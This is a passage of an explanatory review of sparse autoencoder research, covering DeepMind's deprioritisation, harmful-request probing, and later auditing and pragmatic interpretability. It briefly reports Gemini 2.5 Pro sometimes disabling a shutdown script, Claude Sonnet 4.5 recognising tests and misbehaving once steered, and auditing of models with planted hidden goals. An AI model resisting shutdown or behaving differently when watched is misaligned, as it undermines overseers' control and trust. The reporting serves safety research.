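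This is good evidence that SAEs can contribute to a realistic investigation in which nobody has labelled examples because nobody knows what to label. It doesn't show how much they contributed, since the successful teams had other tools and the unsuccessful one lacked the training data as well as the SAE. To isolate the SAE's value, Anthropic would have needed to compare teams whose access differed only in the SAE, with enough teams to rule out differences in skill. The designers had also planted the goal by training the model on documents that described it, which may have made the goal easier to find than one that arises by accident. Later that month, Google DeepMind's team published an experiment on a task that both SAEs and probes could attempt.

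## Why did Google DeepMind's team step back from the method?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to SAE research, which had been its main goal a year earlier. The team explained why in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a long online post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, who led the team. Lewis Smith had criticised the strong feature hypothesis the previous summer.

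The team already thought that current SAEs were far from finding a set of true concepts inside a model, and it was unsure that such a set exists. But a rough picture of a model's computation might still be enough to debug a mysterious failure, or to catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with such problems, they should already let researchers do something new. So they looked for a downstream task that had an objective score, mattered to other people, and gave SAEs a reasonable chance of outperforming other methods.

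### Detecting harmful requests

The team settled on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier that uses only a few SAE latents is less able to do this. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, it might also work better on requests unlike those it trained on. The team didn't expect SAEs to beat the probe on familiar requests, but thought they might on unfamiliar ones.

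The harmful requests in the training data came from HarmBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For the out-of-distribution test, the team used other sources, including one with harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also added jailbreaks, wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards, to some harmful requests. Other prompts contained harmful-sounding text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks from those in training, and the team tended to put the weaker jailbreaks in the training data. The team labeled requests as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model would have complied.

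The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The classifiers read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value over the whole prompt worked about as well as reading only the marker that closes the user's turn. Anthropic's team had found that taking the highest value noticeably helped SAE classifiers on a biology task. Smith and colleagues suggested that in their task the model had already gathered the relevant information at the closing marker.

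The linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution on the same ranking score that AxBench used for detection. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training data, although the best latent from a retrained SAE came close to the probe in some cases.

Sets of several latents did better than a single latent. The team tried sets of 2 to 50, chosen in two ways that gave similar results. These classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar requests but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted for a good SAE. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that it took about 20 latents to fit the training data and that performance out of distribution was "distinctly worse". But in their detailed results, they report that five or more latents closed most of the gap to the probe,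 though a small gap generally remained.

The team worried that the comparison was unfair because its SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not real conversations. It therefore trained new SAEs on chat data alone and continued training existing ones on chat data. Both approaches helped about equally. According to the summary, continued training closed about half the gap to the probe.

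### What the reconstruction left out

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. This probe can use every latent, so a poor choice of latents cannot explain its errors. The table shows how much worse it did than a probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE that rebuilt the activations | Shortfall on training data | Shortfall on familiar test data | Shortfall out of distribution |
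|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After continued training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe on the original activations scores 0.999, and the probe on the reconstruction scores about 0.951, a shortfall of 0.048. The first misorders about one pair of requests in a thousand, and the second about one in twenty.

An SAE splits the activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e, so a probe's score w·x equals w·x̂ + w·e. A probe trained on x̂ cannot use the second term. If some of the evidence of harmful intent is in e, the probe must rely on whatever correlates with that evidence in x̂. Those correlations may hold for requests like those in the training data and fail for others, which is the pattern in the table.

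The training objective makes such losses likely. Suppose two directions each shift the activation by one unit when present, one on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.1%. Leaving out the more common one adds 0.01 to the average squared error, while leaving out the rarer one adds only 0.001. If an SAE has one latent to spare, it will represent the more common direction, even if a safety team needs the rarer one.

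Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. The team added the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's chat data, which should have made the relevant direction more common. It also reset some latents before continuing training, in case all of them were already in use. Neither change made a significant difference. Smith and colleagues thought that their setup might be too noisy to show a difference, and that more prompts might have produced one.

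### A use in cleaning data

SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the harmful and harmless collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, and every harmful example was an instruction, so a classifier could have scored well by checking for a question mark. The team found several such differences, including prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting of the two collections match.

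This made the final comparison harder for SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data. The team assumed that a probe trained on the uncleaned data would have learned the false cues and transferred less well, but it did not report that comparison. It was unclear whether the team would have noticed the question marks with probes alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had shown that ordinary probes can reveal similar flaws, and the team thought probes would probably have worked in its case too. But two of that paper's researchers, Kantamneni and Engels (2025), wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that finding such flaws was considerably easier in practice with SAEs.

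SAE latents can reveal flaws in a dataset even when no SAE exists for the model that will use the data. The team pointed out that researchers could run the data through Gemma 2 and inspect its SAE latents before training anything on a larger model.

### Why one experiment was not the reason

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own". In an online exchange that Marks copied into the comments on the post, Nanda gave three reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks. Researchers had found many faults in them, such as absorption and missing features. The few successes seemed narrow or contrived, or involved discovering things rather than doing a task better. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved.

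Researchers outside the team found many of the known faults. The post refers readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) for a fuller list. Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote that review with researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and several universities.

The team's main argument was that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat a good baseline. No single failure proved much, because nobody knew which tasks suit SAEs best. The clearest success was the experiment on regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE could easily capture. Smith and colleagues also saw "signs of life" in removing concepts from image generators, auditing models, and generating hypotheses about labelled texts.

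Few researchers had run practical comparisons in 2024, so the lack of wins was weaker evidence against the method than it would have been after a hundred serious attempts. It was still some evidence, because people had strong reasons to look for a win and several teams that looked had found losses instead.

Two of the best successes had also become weaker evidence for the method, as Marks, who had worked on both, acknowledged. In the experiment with biographies of professors and nurses, simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. In Anthropic's auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

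Marks argued instead that if a method that involves no interpretability works, as in results like these, then interpretability as a whole matters less than people thought, and SAEs are not especially to blame. Conmy partly agreed, saying he had lowered his expectations of interpretability in general, but he still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

Marks also thought interpretability researchers had chosen their practical tasks badly. He expected SAEs to be most useful where people cannot get data that isolate what they care about. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that separate a model's answer from its prediction of what the user believes. The biographies were another such case, since no label separated profession from gender. But anyone can collect clear examples of harmful intent. This is a good objection to treating the DeepMind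 experiment as a test of SAEs in general. A reply on the forum questioned whether people would lack the data they need in practice if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

Marks accepted that SAEs should already be useful, writing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague interpretability should be useful now. Kantamneni and Engels agreed that further work on current SAEs needed better evidence of usefulness, but noted that many scientific advances had taken years to become useful.

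### How independent was the parallel evidence?

Smith and colleagues named three studies that had found negative results on other tasks: the probing study by Kantamneni, Engels and others; *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024); and AxBench, by Wu and colleagues. Two of the three shared authors with the DeepMind post, and all three used DeepMind's dictionaries.

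| Study | Task | Authors in common with the DeepMind post | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | Probing | Nanda and Rajamanoharan | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope |
| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Conmy | Gemma Scope and their own |
| Wu and colleagues | Detection and steering | None | Gemma Scope |

The probing study overlaps most with the DeepMind post. Nanda was the study's senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the post's two lead authors, advised on it. Both projects mainly used layer 20 of a version of Gemma 2 9B and tested whether a few latents transfer better than a probe. Their agreement is closer to one finding checked twice than to two separate findings, although the probing study covered 113 datasets and repeated its main results on a Llama model with another group's SAEs.

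The unlearning study is less closely related, but its result was more mixed than the post's brief mention suggests. Farrell and colleagues tested a Gemma model only on questions about hazardous biology that it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the answers, so that lucky guesses would not count. For a similar amount of forgetting, editing latents harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than retraining did, but it appeared to harm its predictions of ordinary text less. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), released in the same month as the DeepMind post, reached a more favourable conclusion.

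AxBench came from Stanford and a separate research group, with no DeepMind author. Atticus Geiger worked on both AxBench and the comparison between latents and neurons for facts about cities, so the outside evidence did not come from entirely separate groups either. AxBench used Gemma Scope, so a fault specific to those dictionaries could have affected its result too. The post cites one more outside result, Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

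A rough calculation shows why the overlap matters. Suppose a method that is a large advance would beat a good baseline in half of all fair tests, and a merely handy one in a fifth. Each loss then multiplies the odds that the method is a large advance by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Four independent losses, including DeepMind's own, would cut those odds to about 15% of their starting value. If shared people and shared dictionaries make the four losses worth only two independent ones, the odds fall to about 39% of that value. These rates are invented, but with any similar ones the evidence still counts against SAEs, though less strongly than four independent losses would.

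The results are more credible because the researchers had reasons to want SAEs to succeed. Nanda's team had built Gemma Scope, and he had mentored many of the people who worked on SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers who want a method to succeed are more likely to stop too early when it looks good than when it looks bad. These teams were also experienced with SAEs, so the SAEs are unlikely to have lost because they were used badly. The overlap in authors could still have led to shared blind spots, for instance about which tasks were worth testing.

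### Would a perfect SAE have won?

After the experiment, Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They divided what a classifier can learn into noise, which disappears with enough data; false cues, which work on familiar data but fail elsewhere; and the true signal, which works everywhere. Both methods had enough data to deal with the noise, so the SAE could do better only if a few latents favoured the true signal over false cues more strongly than a probe does.

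The team had assumed this would happen because harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, each with its own latent. Its post lists several ways this could be wrong. Harmful intent may not be such a combination, in which case even an SAE that found exactly the model's own concepts would fail. The SAE may represent the right concepts poorly or lack some of them, which better training might fix. Or the SAE may also have good latents for the false cues, so that keeping the classifier small does not favor the true signal. The team guessed that several of these problems contributed but could not say how much each did.

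Marks went further, expecting that even if an SAE divided activations completely into concepts people can understand, a classifier on a few latents might not transfer much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a question more about classifiers than SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use.

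A reader of the post suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from harmful intent as the labellers understood it. An accurate SAE would then find the model's version and lose to a probe trained on the labels, even though the SAE described the model better. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would be a better test of whether latents match the model's own concepts. However, the probe's direction also worked on requests from other sources, which would be surprising if harmful intent were just a quirk of one set of labels. Smith and colleagues made a similar argument against the idea that the concept is too vague.

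The experiment also could not have shown a meaningful advantage for the SAE, because the probe it was compared with scored 0.999. Nanda said he would have been happy with an SAE that was slightly worse than the probe, because that would have suggested it had found roughly the right concepts. But he regarded the large gap as a bad sign whatever its cause, since safety researchers need to detect harmful intent.

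The result is therefore strong evidence that current SAEs are the wrong tool for detecting a known danger when labelled examples are available. It also gave the team a practical reason to favour probes, which took little compute and had done far better than expected. It is weak evidence about whether SAEs describe a model's own concepts, because several of the explanations for their worse performance could be true even if the dictionary were accurate.

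### What the team decided

The team gave what the post calls "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, a lower priority "for the moment", but kept SAEs as one of its tools. It planned to study how models change between versions, models that researchers train to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to fundamental research on SAEs if it found an important and tractable question or if others made real progress on their main faults. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later set out a broader change of strategy, in December 2025.

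Smith and colleagues thought SAEs were especially promising for exploring strange behaviour that nobody understands yet, and they did not ask others to stop working on them. But they thought that standard SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, a related tool that reads from several layers or models at once, were all unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so.

The team also wanted future SAE work to pick a known fault, find its cause, and check that a proposed remedy fixes it, rather than pursue slightly better reconstruction at the same sparsity. They cited the Matryoshka SAE, which had made progress on absorption, as an encouraging example. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, since a practical tool may not need the best possible dictionary.

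The same post describes some of the work the team was leaving unfinished. Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens and are hard to interpret, and the JumpReLU penalty does not specifically discourage them. It penalises two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens the same as a pair active on 19% and 1%, because both pairs have the same average. The team added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 for the even pair and about 0.036 for the uneven one, so training favours the even pair.

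This removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse, but the team did not know whether it had improved the SAE. The new term might just split one unreadable latent into several, and nobody had tested the result on steering or probing. In the comments, a team member wrote that they would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing with SAE work.

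In the most quoted part of the announcement, the team speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, because such a large effort had made most sense when it seemed that SAEs might transform everything else in the field. Smith and colleagues explained why they thought the expected benefit had fallen, but they did not estimate how much of the field was working on SAEs or how much should have been.

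## Did researchers leave the method after the announcement?

Some researchers left, some stayed, and new ones arrived. On LessWrong, the forum where DeepMind's team posted its announcement, posts about SAEs fell from 38 per quarter in mid-2024 to 6 in late 2025, but the fall began before the announcement. Academic groups were still publishing SAE papers in September 2026, and Anthropic was using SAE latents in its safety work. In December 2025 the DeepMind team moved further from its old programme and urged other interpretability researchers to do the same.

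### Posts, papers and people

Many AI safety researchers post early results on LessWrong, where users tag posts by topic. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page lists 189 posts up to 25 November 2026. One dates from December 2022, and the table groups the rest by quarter.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
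| 2024 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| 2025 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2026 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 (to 25 November) |

The DeepMind announcement is the last post in the first quarter of 2025, so the second quarter is the first one after it. The count had already halved from its peak before that quarter began. The announcement may have sped up the decline, but it did not start it.

Readers lost interest early too. Half of the 80 posts from the first nine months of 2024 have at least 50 points, the forum's measure of readers' approval, but only 3 of the 24 from the last three months do. The drop came after the papers on absorption and the strong feature hypothesis but before most of the practical comparisons. Of the 48 posts since the announcement, 8 have at least 50 points. The most popular post of 2026 links to Goodfire's work on a rival approach, which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations.

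These counts cover one community and miss posts that users forgot to file under the topic. Academic papers show a different pattern. Lamsiyah and colleagues sorted the 138 studies in their survey by year and main topic.

| Year of published version | Studies | Mainly on dictionary design | Mainly on safety and alignment | Mainly on speech, images or other media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
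| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures are not a growth curve. They searched mainly for publications from 2024 onwards, kept 138 of the 194 studies they found, and dated each by its published version, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. The figures do show that researchers were still publishing many SAE studies a year and a half after the announcement. They also suggest a shift away from dictionary design, the work closest to what DeepMind had stopped prioritising. Papers mainly about dictionary design made up 28% of the 2024 studies and 15% of the 2026 ones.

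Estimates of how many people do this work are rougher. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding*, part of a 2025 overview of the field, gives an estimate of 50 to 100 full-time equivalents without explaining it. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers had estimated about 50 positions in all of mechanistic interpretability. But the reviewers may have counted students and part-time researchers whom Anthropic left out, so the two estimates cannot be used to measure growth.

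### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models. Both papers describe attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's active latents affect one another and the model's answer to a particular prompt.

The researchers first replace the model's layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to every later layer. They then add the transcoder's errors on a given prompt as separate terms, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. They keep the original attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, fixed. The input to any latent is then a sum in which each earlier latent contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight.

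In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. To use invented numbers, if a latent for Texas has the value 3 and a weight of 0.5 into a latent that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5. If a latent for capitals contributes 0.8 and one for Dallas 0.2, the total is 2.5, and 60% of it comes from the Texas latent. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in a graph, delete the weak ones, and label what is left. To test the graph, they change the latents in the original model. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

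A graph like this can suggest that the model identified the state before naming its capital. A list of active latents is weaker evidence of this. But the graph does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The error terms are also uninterpretable. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

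Attribution graphs kept a good deal of research effort in sparse dictionary learning, despite the DeepMind team's doubts about transcoders. The attribution graph papers cannot have been a reply to DeepMind, since they appeared a day later and must have taken many months. That May, Anthropic released software for making the graphs and Neuronpedia provided the web display, so outsiders could again adopt a method that a leading laboratory had developed and made easy to use.

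### From research subject to auditing tool

Anthropic also used SAE latents to examine its own models before and after release. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Anthropic's researchers usually begin with a transcript of a model behaving worryingly and look for the latents active in it. These sometimes point to a wider tendency, such as distress or the model's awareness that it is being tested. The researchers can then use the latents to monitor other transcripts, or build an attribution graph of the behaviour.

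This is close to the exploratory use that Smith and colleagues had thought most promising. It is also laborious, because even a short transcript can have thousands of active latents, many of them about syntax or particular words. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic published with the model, the researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of latents.

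In the June update, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson described a different remedy, the turn-averaged SAE. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. If 100 latents are active on each token, a turn of 1,000 tokens gives a reader 100,000 values to interpret, while the averaged version gives 100.

They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weights model from Alibaba. Asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge a larger set of turns. Given a turn's active latents, it picked the right turn from ten 74% of the time with the averaged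 SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. But it preferred the averaged latents as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. The update does not compare this method with having a model read and summarise the transcript, which is the obvious alternative and needs less compute.

Anthropic's best-known audit from this period did not depend on an SAE. The company's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that Anthropic's researchers got round this by taking the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracting it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Anthropic's continued use of SAEs is therefore evidence that they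 help its auditors, but not that they replaced simpler tools.

### Groups that changed direction

Lee Sharkey, who had led the Conjecture project that first concentrated on SAEs for language models, began to move away from them before DeepMind did. In January 2025 he and colleagues, including Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, proposed decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. The parts should add up to the original network, each should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input.

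Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weight matrix is the sum of one matrix that only doubles the first input and another that only triples the second. On the input (1, 0), the second matrix contributes nothing, so the first fully describes what the layer does to that input. An SAE trained on the layer's output would describe the output values, and researchers would have to work out the doubling and tripling separately.

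The first experiments used toy networks. Sharkey later joined Goodfire, which published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. He had proposed the alternative two months before DeepMind's announcement and had already helped to show that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic, so DeepMind's decision doesn't explain his move away from SAEs.

Goodfire kept using SAEs alongside this work. In October 2025 the company described a system for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that detects personal information by applying probes to SAE latents. Goodfire also lists a January 2026 study that used interpretability to identify possible biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Other Goodfire researchers studied how the straight directions in an SAE relate to curved structures in a network, and found three ways that lines can represent a curve. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has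 a financial interest in using SAEs, but it also had a commercial reason to drop a tool that failed its customers.

At OpenAI, Leo Gao, who had led the GPT-4 project, also took up another approach. In November 2025 he and colleagues described language models trained from the start with nearly all their weights at zero, so that each computation involves few connections. Elhage and colleagues had listed a similar strategy, building models without superposition, alongside dictionary learning in 2022. Other OpenAI researchers were still testing SAEs as monitors in April 2025.

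Nanda co-authored 12 of the 43 works on sparse coding that the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists for 2025. Several of the 12, including the probing study and the Matryoshka paper, had appeared as preprints or posts before the March announcement. His team also released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the same month it called for a new approach. A team that no longer wants to improve SAEs may still want others to have good ones for exploration.

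### Uses outside the original programme

Some of the academic growth came from researchers whose work depended little on whether latents are a model's true variables. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal et al., 2026) applied them to search. Some search systems represent each document as a long list of weights, one for each word in a vocabulary. Most of the weights are zero, so a query needs to be compared only with documents that share a non-zero entry. Formal's team used SAE latents in place of words. Their models did better than the vocabulary-based kind on multilingual text and unfamiliar subjects, and the largest, with 7 billion parameters, was among the best on a standard multilingual benchmark. A latent in such a system only has to help find documents, whether or not the original model uses it.

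Other groups applied SAEs to speech recognition, image generators and models that handle both pictures and text. Such studies make up a sixth of the survey's papers from 2026, up from none in 2024. Ready-made training software probably helped, since a method developed for text activations can run on any list of numbers.

The clearest defence of continued work came from researchers who accepted the negative results. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML, argued that SAEs may be worse than other tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody had specified. The group had circulated this argument in mid-2025. The distinction fits most of the earlier results, because harmful requests and steering targets were known concepts, while the hidden goal in Anthropic's auditing game was not. The group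 proposed uses in auditing and safety, and in the social and health sciences, where a researcher may have thousands of texts and no list of what to look for.

### Delay or continued belief?

A paper published in late 2025 may have begun in 2024, so its publication is weak evidence of what its authors thought of SAEs after the announcement. The survey also dates the study by Thomas Heap and colleagues, which found readable latents in untrained transformers, to 2026, although it first appeared in early 2025. The 2025 and 2026 totals therefore include some work that researchers chose to do during the boom.

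Josh Engels's work shows that researchers can publish a project's results after losing confidence in it. He helped lead the probing study, posted *Negative Results on Group SAEs* in May 2025, and by December had co-authored the DeepMind team's new strategy. Anyone counting papers would treat the May post as a sign of activity, though it reported disappointing results for an SAE variant.

Delay cannot explain everything, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite at least nine ICLR 2026 papers with SAEs in their titles, and that conference took submissions in September 2025, six months after the announcement. They also cite at least five preprints from August and September 2026, on subjects such as backdoors, refusals and web search queries. Few projects of that size take 17 months, so most of these researchers probably chose SAEs when the negative results were easy to find.

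Their reasons are harder to establish. Some had arguments like Peng's, and some, like Formal's group, had a task on which the latents worked. Others may have continued because they already had the software and dictionaries. David Chanin clearly continued out of conviction, since he had helped discover absorption and could have left with the others. He posted about a new way of training SAEs in December 2025, and about letting Claude run its own research to improve them in March 2026. The second post earned 102 points and was one of the few on the subject that year to attract much attention.

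The counts suggest a change in who worked on SAEs. Posts declined most on the forum whose readers had followed the SAE debate closely, while the later papers came increasingly from academic language and vision researchers. Safety researchers may have changed their views first because they saw the criticism first. They may also have been more willing to follow Nanda in abandoning the method, as some had followed him in adopting it.

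### The pragmatic pivot

On 1 December 2025 Nanda, Engels, Arthur Conmy and five colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as their guiding aim. They would now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and use whatever method solved them, including methods that don't examine the model's internals.

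Each project would have an eventual goal, its "North Star", and a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal. To study hidden aims in future systems, for example, researchers might set up an auditing game like Anthropic's. They could still choose a subject out of curiosity, but the team aimed to look for results after two weeks and recommended no more than one extension if a project had produced nothing that could be tested. It also recommended spending a few days on prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before trying anything complicated.

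In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. While solving maths problems in a computer environment, it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the script that would do this. The team first read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They then added an instruction that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. This investigation required neither an SAE nor access to the model's activations.

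SAEs were the main cautionary example. In his talk the next day, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but had learned more once it asked what SAEs could do. He made much the same distinction as Peng's group, calling SAEs "actually pretty great" for finding unexpected explanations.

The team explicitly meant the post to influence other groups, and Nanda wrote when announcing it that other interpretability researchers should "follow suit". The team admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, and it offered no count. Its members also disagreed about how much basic science to keep. The team wanted the next researcher to move towards pragmatism because its impression was that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work. Like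 its March remark about over-investment, this was the judgement of experienced people, not a measurement.

### Objections to the pivot

A commenter on the post objected that major discoveries are hard to justify in advance. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and would have achieved little if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. On this view, pressure to show impact steers people away from the kind of understanding that might eventually solve the problem.

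Famous successes are poor evidence for this by themselves, since people whose curiosity led nowhere are forgotten. The history of SAEs is a better test. Conjecture published its first report in December 2022 but did not report promising signs on real language models until 30 April 2023, four and a half months later. A team that allowed itself two weeks and one extension on real models would have stopped by January and missed a tool that later helped to uncover a hidden objective. Under the same rule, though, DeepMind's team might have run practical tests early in 2024 instead of late in the year. So the right limit depends on how early a useful idea usually shows promise, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

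The team conceded that undirected research might produce more of the rare large breakthroughs, and it wanted some of the field to continue that research. Others in the comments replied that most progress is incremental, and that many researchers sincerely expect partial measures to greatly reduce the risk from AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether safety requires a deep theory of intelligence, which comparing SAEs with probes could not settle.

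Another objection is about research that survives the tests. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, distinguished learning how a model works from improving a chosen measure. Methods that look inside a model take more resources to use than methods that only read its output, but under the pragmatic approach both face the same test. Yogesh expected researchers to keep whatever passed it and stop asking whether they had understood anything.

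His example was the natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic introduced in May 2026 that trains Claude to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explanation might describe thoughts the activation does not contain. Yogesh argued that the method could therefore fail as an explanation and mislead anyone who relied on it for monitoring.

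The example shows that a tool can look useful without improving understanding, but not that DeepMind's advice caused this, since a different laboratory built the tool. DeepMind's team had also answered part of the objection in advance. It allowed a proxy task to be any prediction that could prove an explanation wrong, such as what a model will do after a particular change, and a task like that does measure understanding. But the team could not guarantee that busy researchers would choose such tasks when a detection score is easier to report. Reconstruction scores had a similar appeal for SAE researchers in 2024.

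### Did the call start a second convergence?

Pragmatic work seems to have quickly become a recognised category. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gave it its own entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which defines it in almost the same terms as the DeepMind post, with lightweight tools, proxy tasks and no complete reverse-engineering. The reviewers estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worked on it, compared with 50 to 100 on sparse coding. But their list of names includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom works full-time on interpretability. The estimate also dates from the same period as the DeepMind post, so it is too early to show any response to the post.

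Much of this work had also started independently. The review lists only three outputs under the heading, and one is Anthropic's auditing game from March 2025, nine months before DeepMind's call. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had run the Sonnet 4.5 audit by the autumn, using a different approach from the one DeepMind recommended. Its researchers follow their curiosity until they understand a behaviour, and use an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. The DeepMind team credited several people outside the company with making the case earlier.

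Yogesh wrote in 2026 that he had been seeing more of the pragmatic worldview, but this is one reader's impression. Research that year was varied. Anthropic worked on turn-averaged SAEs and natural language autoencoders, Goodfire decomposed weights, and academics applied SAEs to search and speech. A second convergence would also look different from the first, because the call recommends a way of judging projects, not a technique. Groups that followed it with different methods could still crowd onto the same few proxy tasks, such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, and a count of papers by method would not show this.

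Leading laboratories were still publishing tools that others examined within weeks. LessWrong lists a June 2026 post about natural language autoencoders, seven weeks after Anthropic announced them, and a September post that used SAEs to check whether the natural language autoencoders' explanations were legitimate. The June post had 15 points and the September post had 1, compared with 289 for Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs.

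## What have tests since March 2025 found?

Later tests mostly confirmed that SAEs perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already know what they want to detect or produce. They also raised a new doubt about several of the scores that guided SAE research, because SAEs that had little chance to learn anything scored almost as high. The favourable results come mainly from researchers who used SAEs to find something they had not thought of in advance. Some defenders therefore propose using SAEs for discovery and other tools for known targets, which fits much of the evidence but not all of it.

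### SAEs with random parts

Thomas Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and found that an SAE's label scores barely fell. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead. For each latent, an SAE learns which activations switch it on (this depends on the encoder weights W) and which direction it adds to the reconstruction (its column of D). If high scores show that an SAE has found the model's features, fixing either at random values should sharply lower the scores.

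They built three baselines this way. In the frozen-decoder SAE, every latent keeps the random direction it gets before training, so training can only adjust when the latent is active and how strongly. The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions but lets them move a little. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has dropped below 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, is pulled back. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the weights W stay random, so what each latent responds to is random, and training sets only the directions and the threshold for activity.

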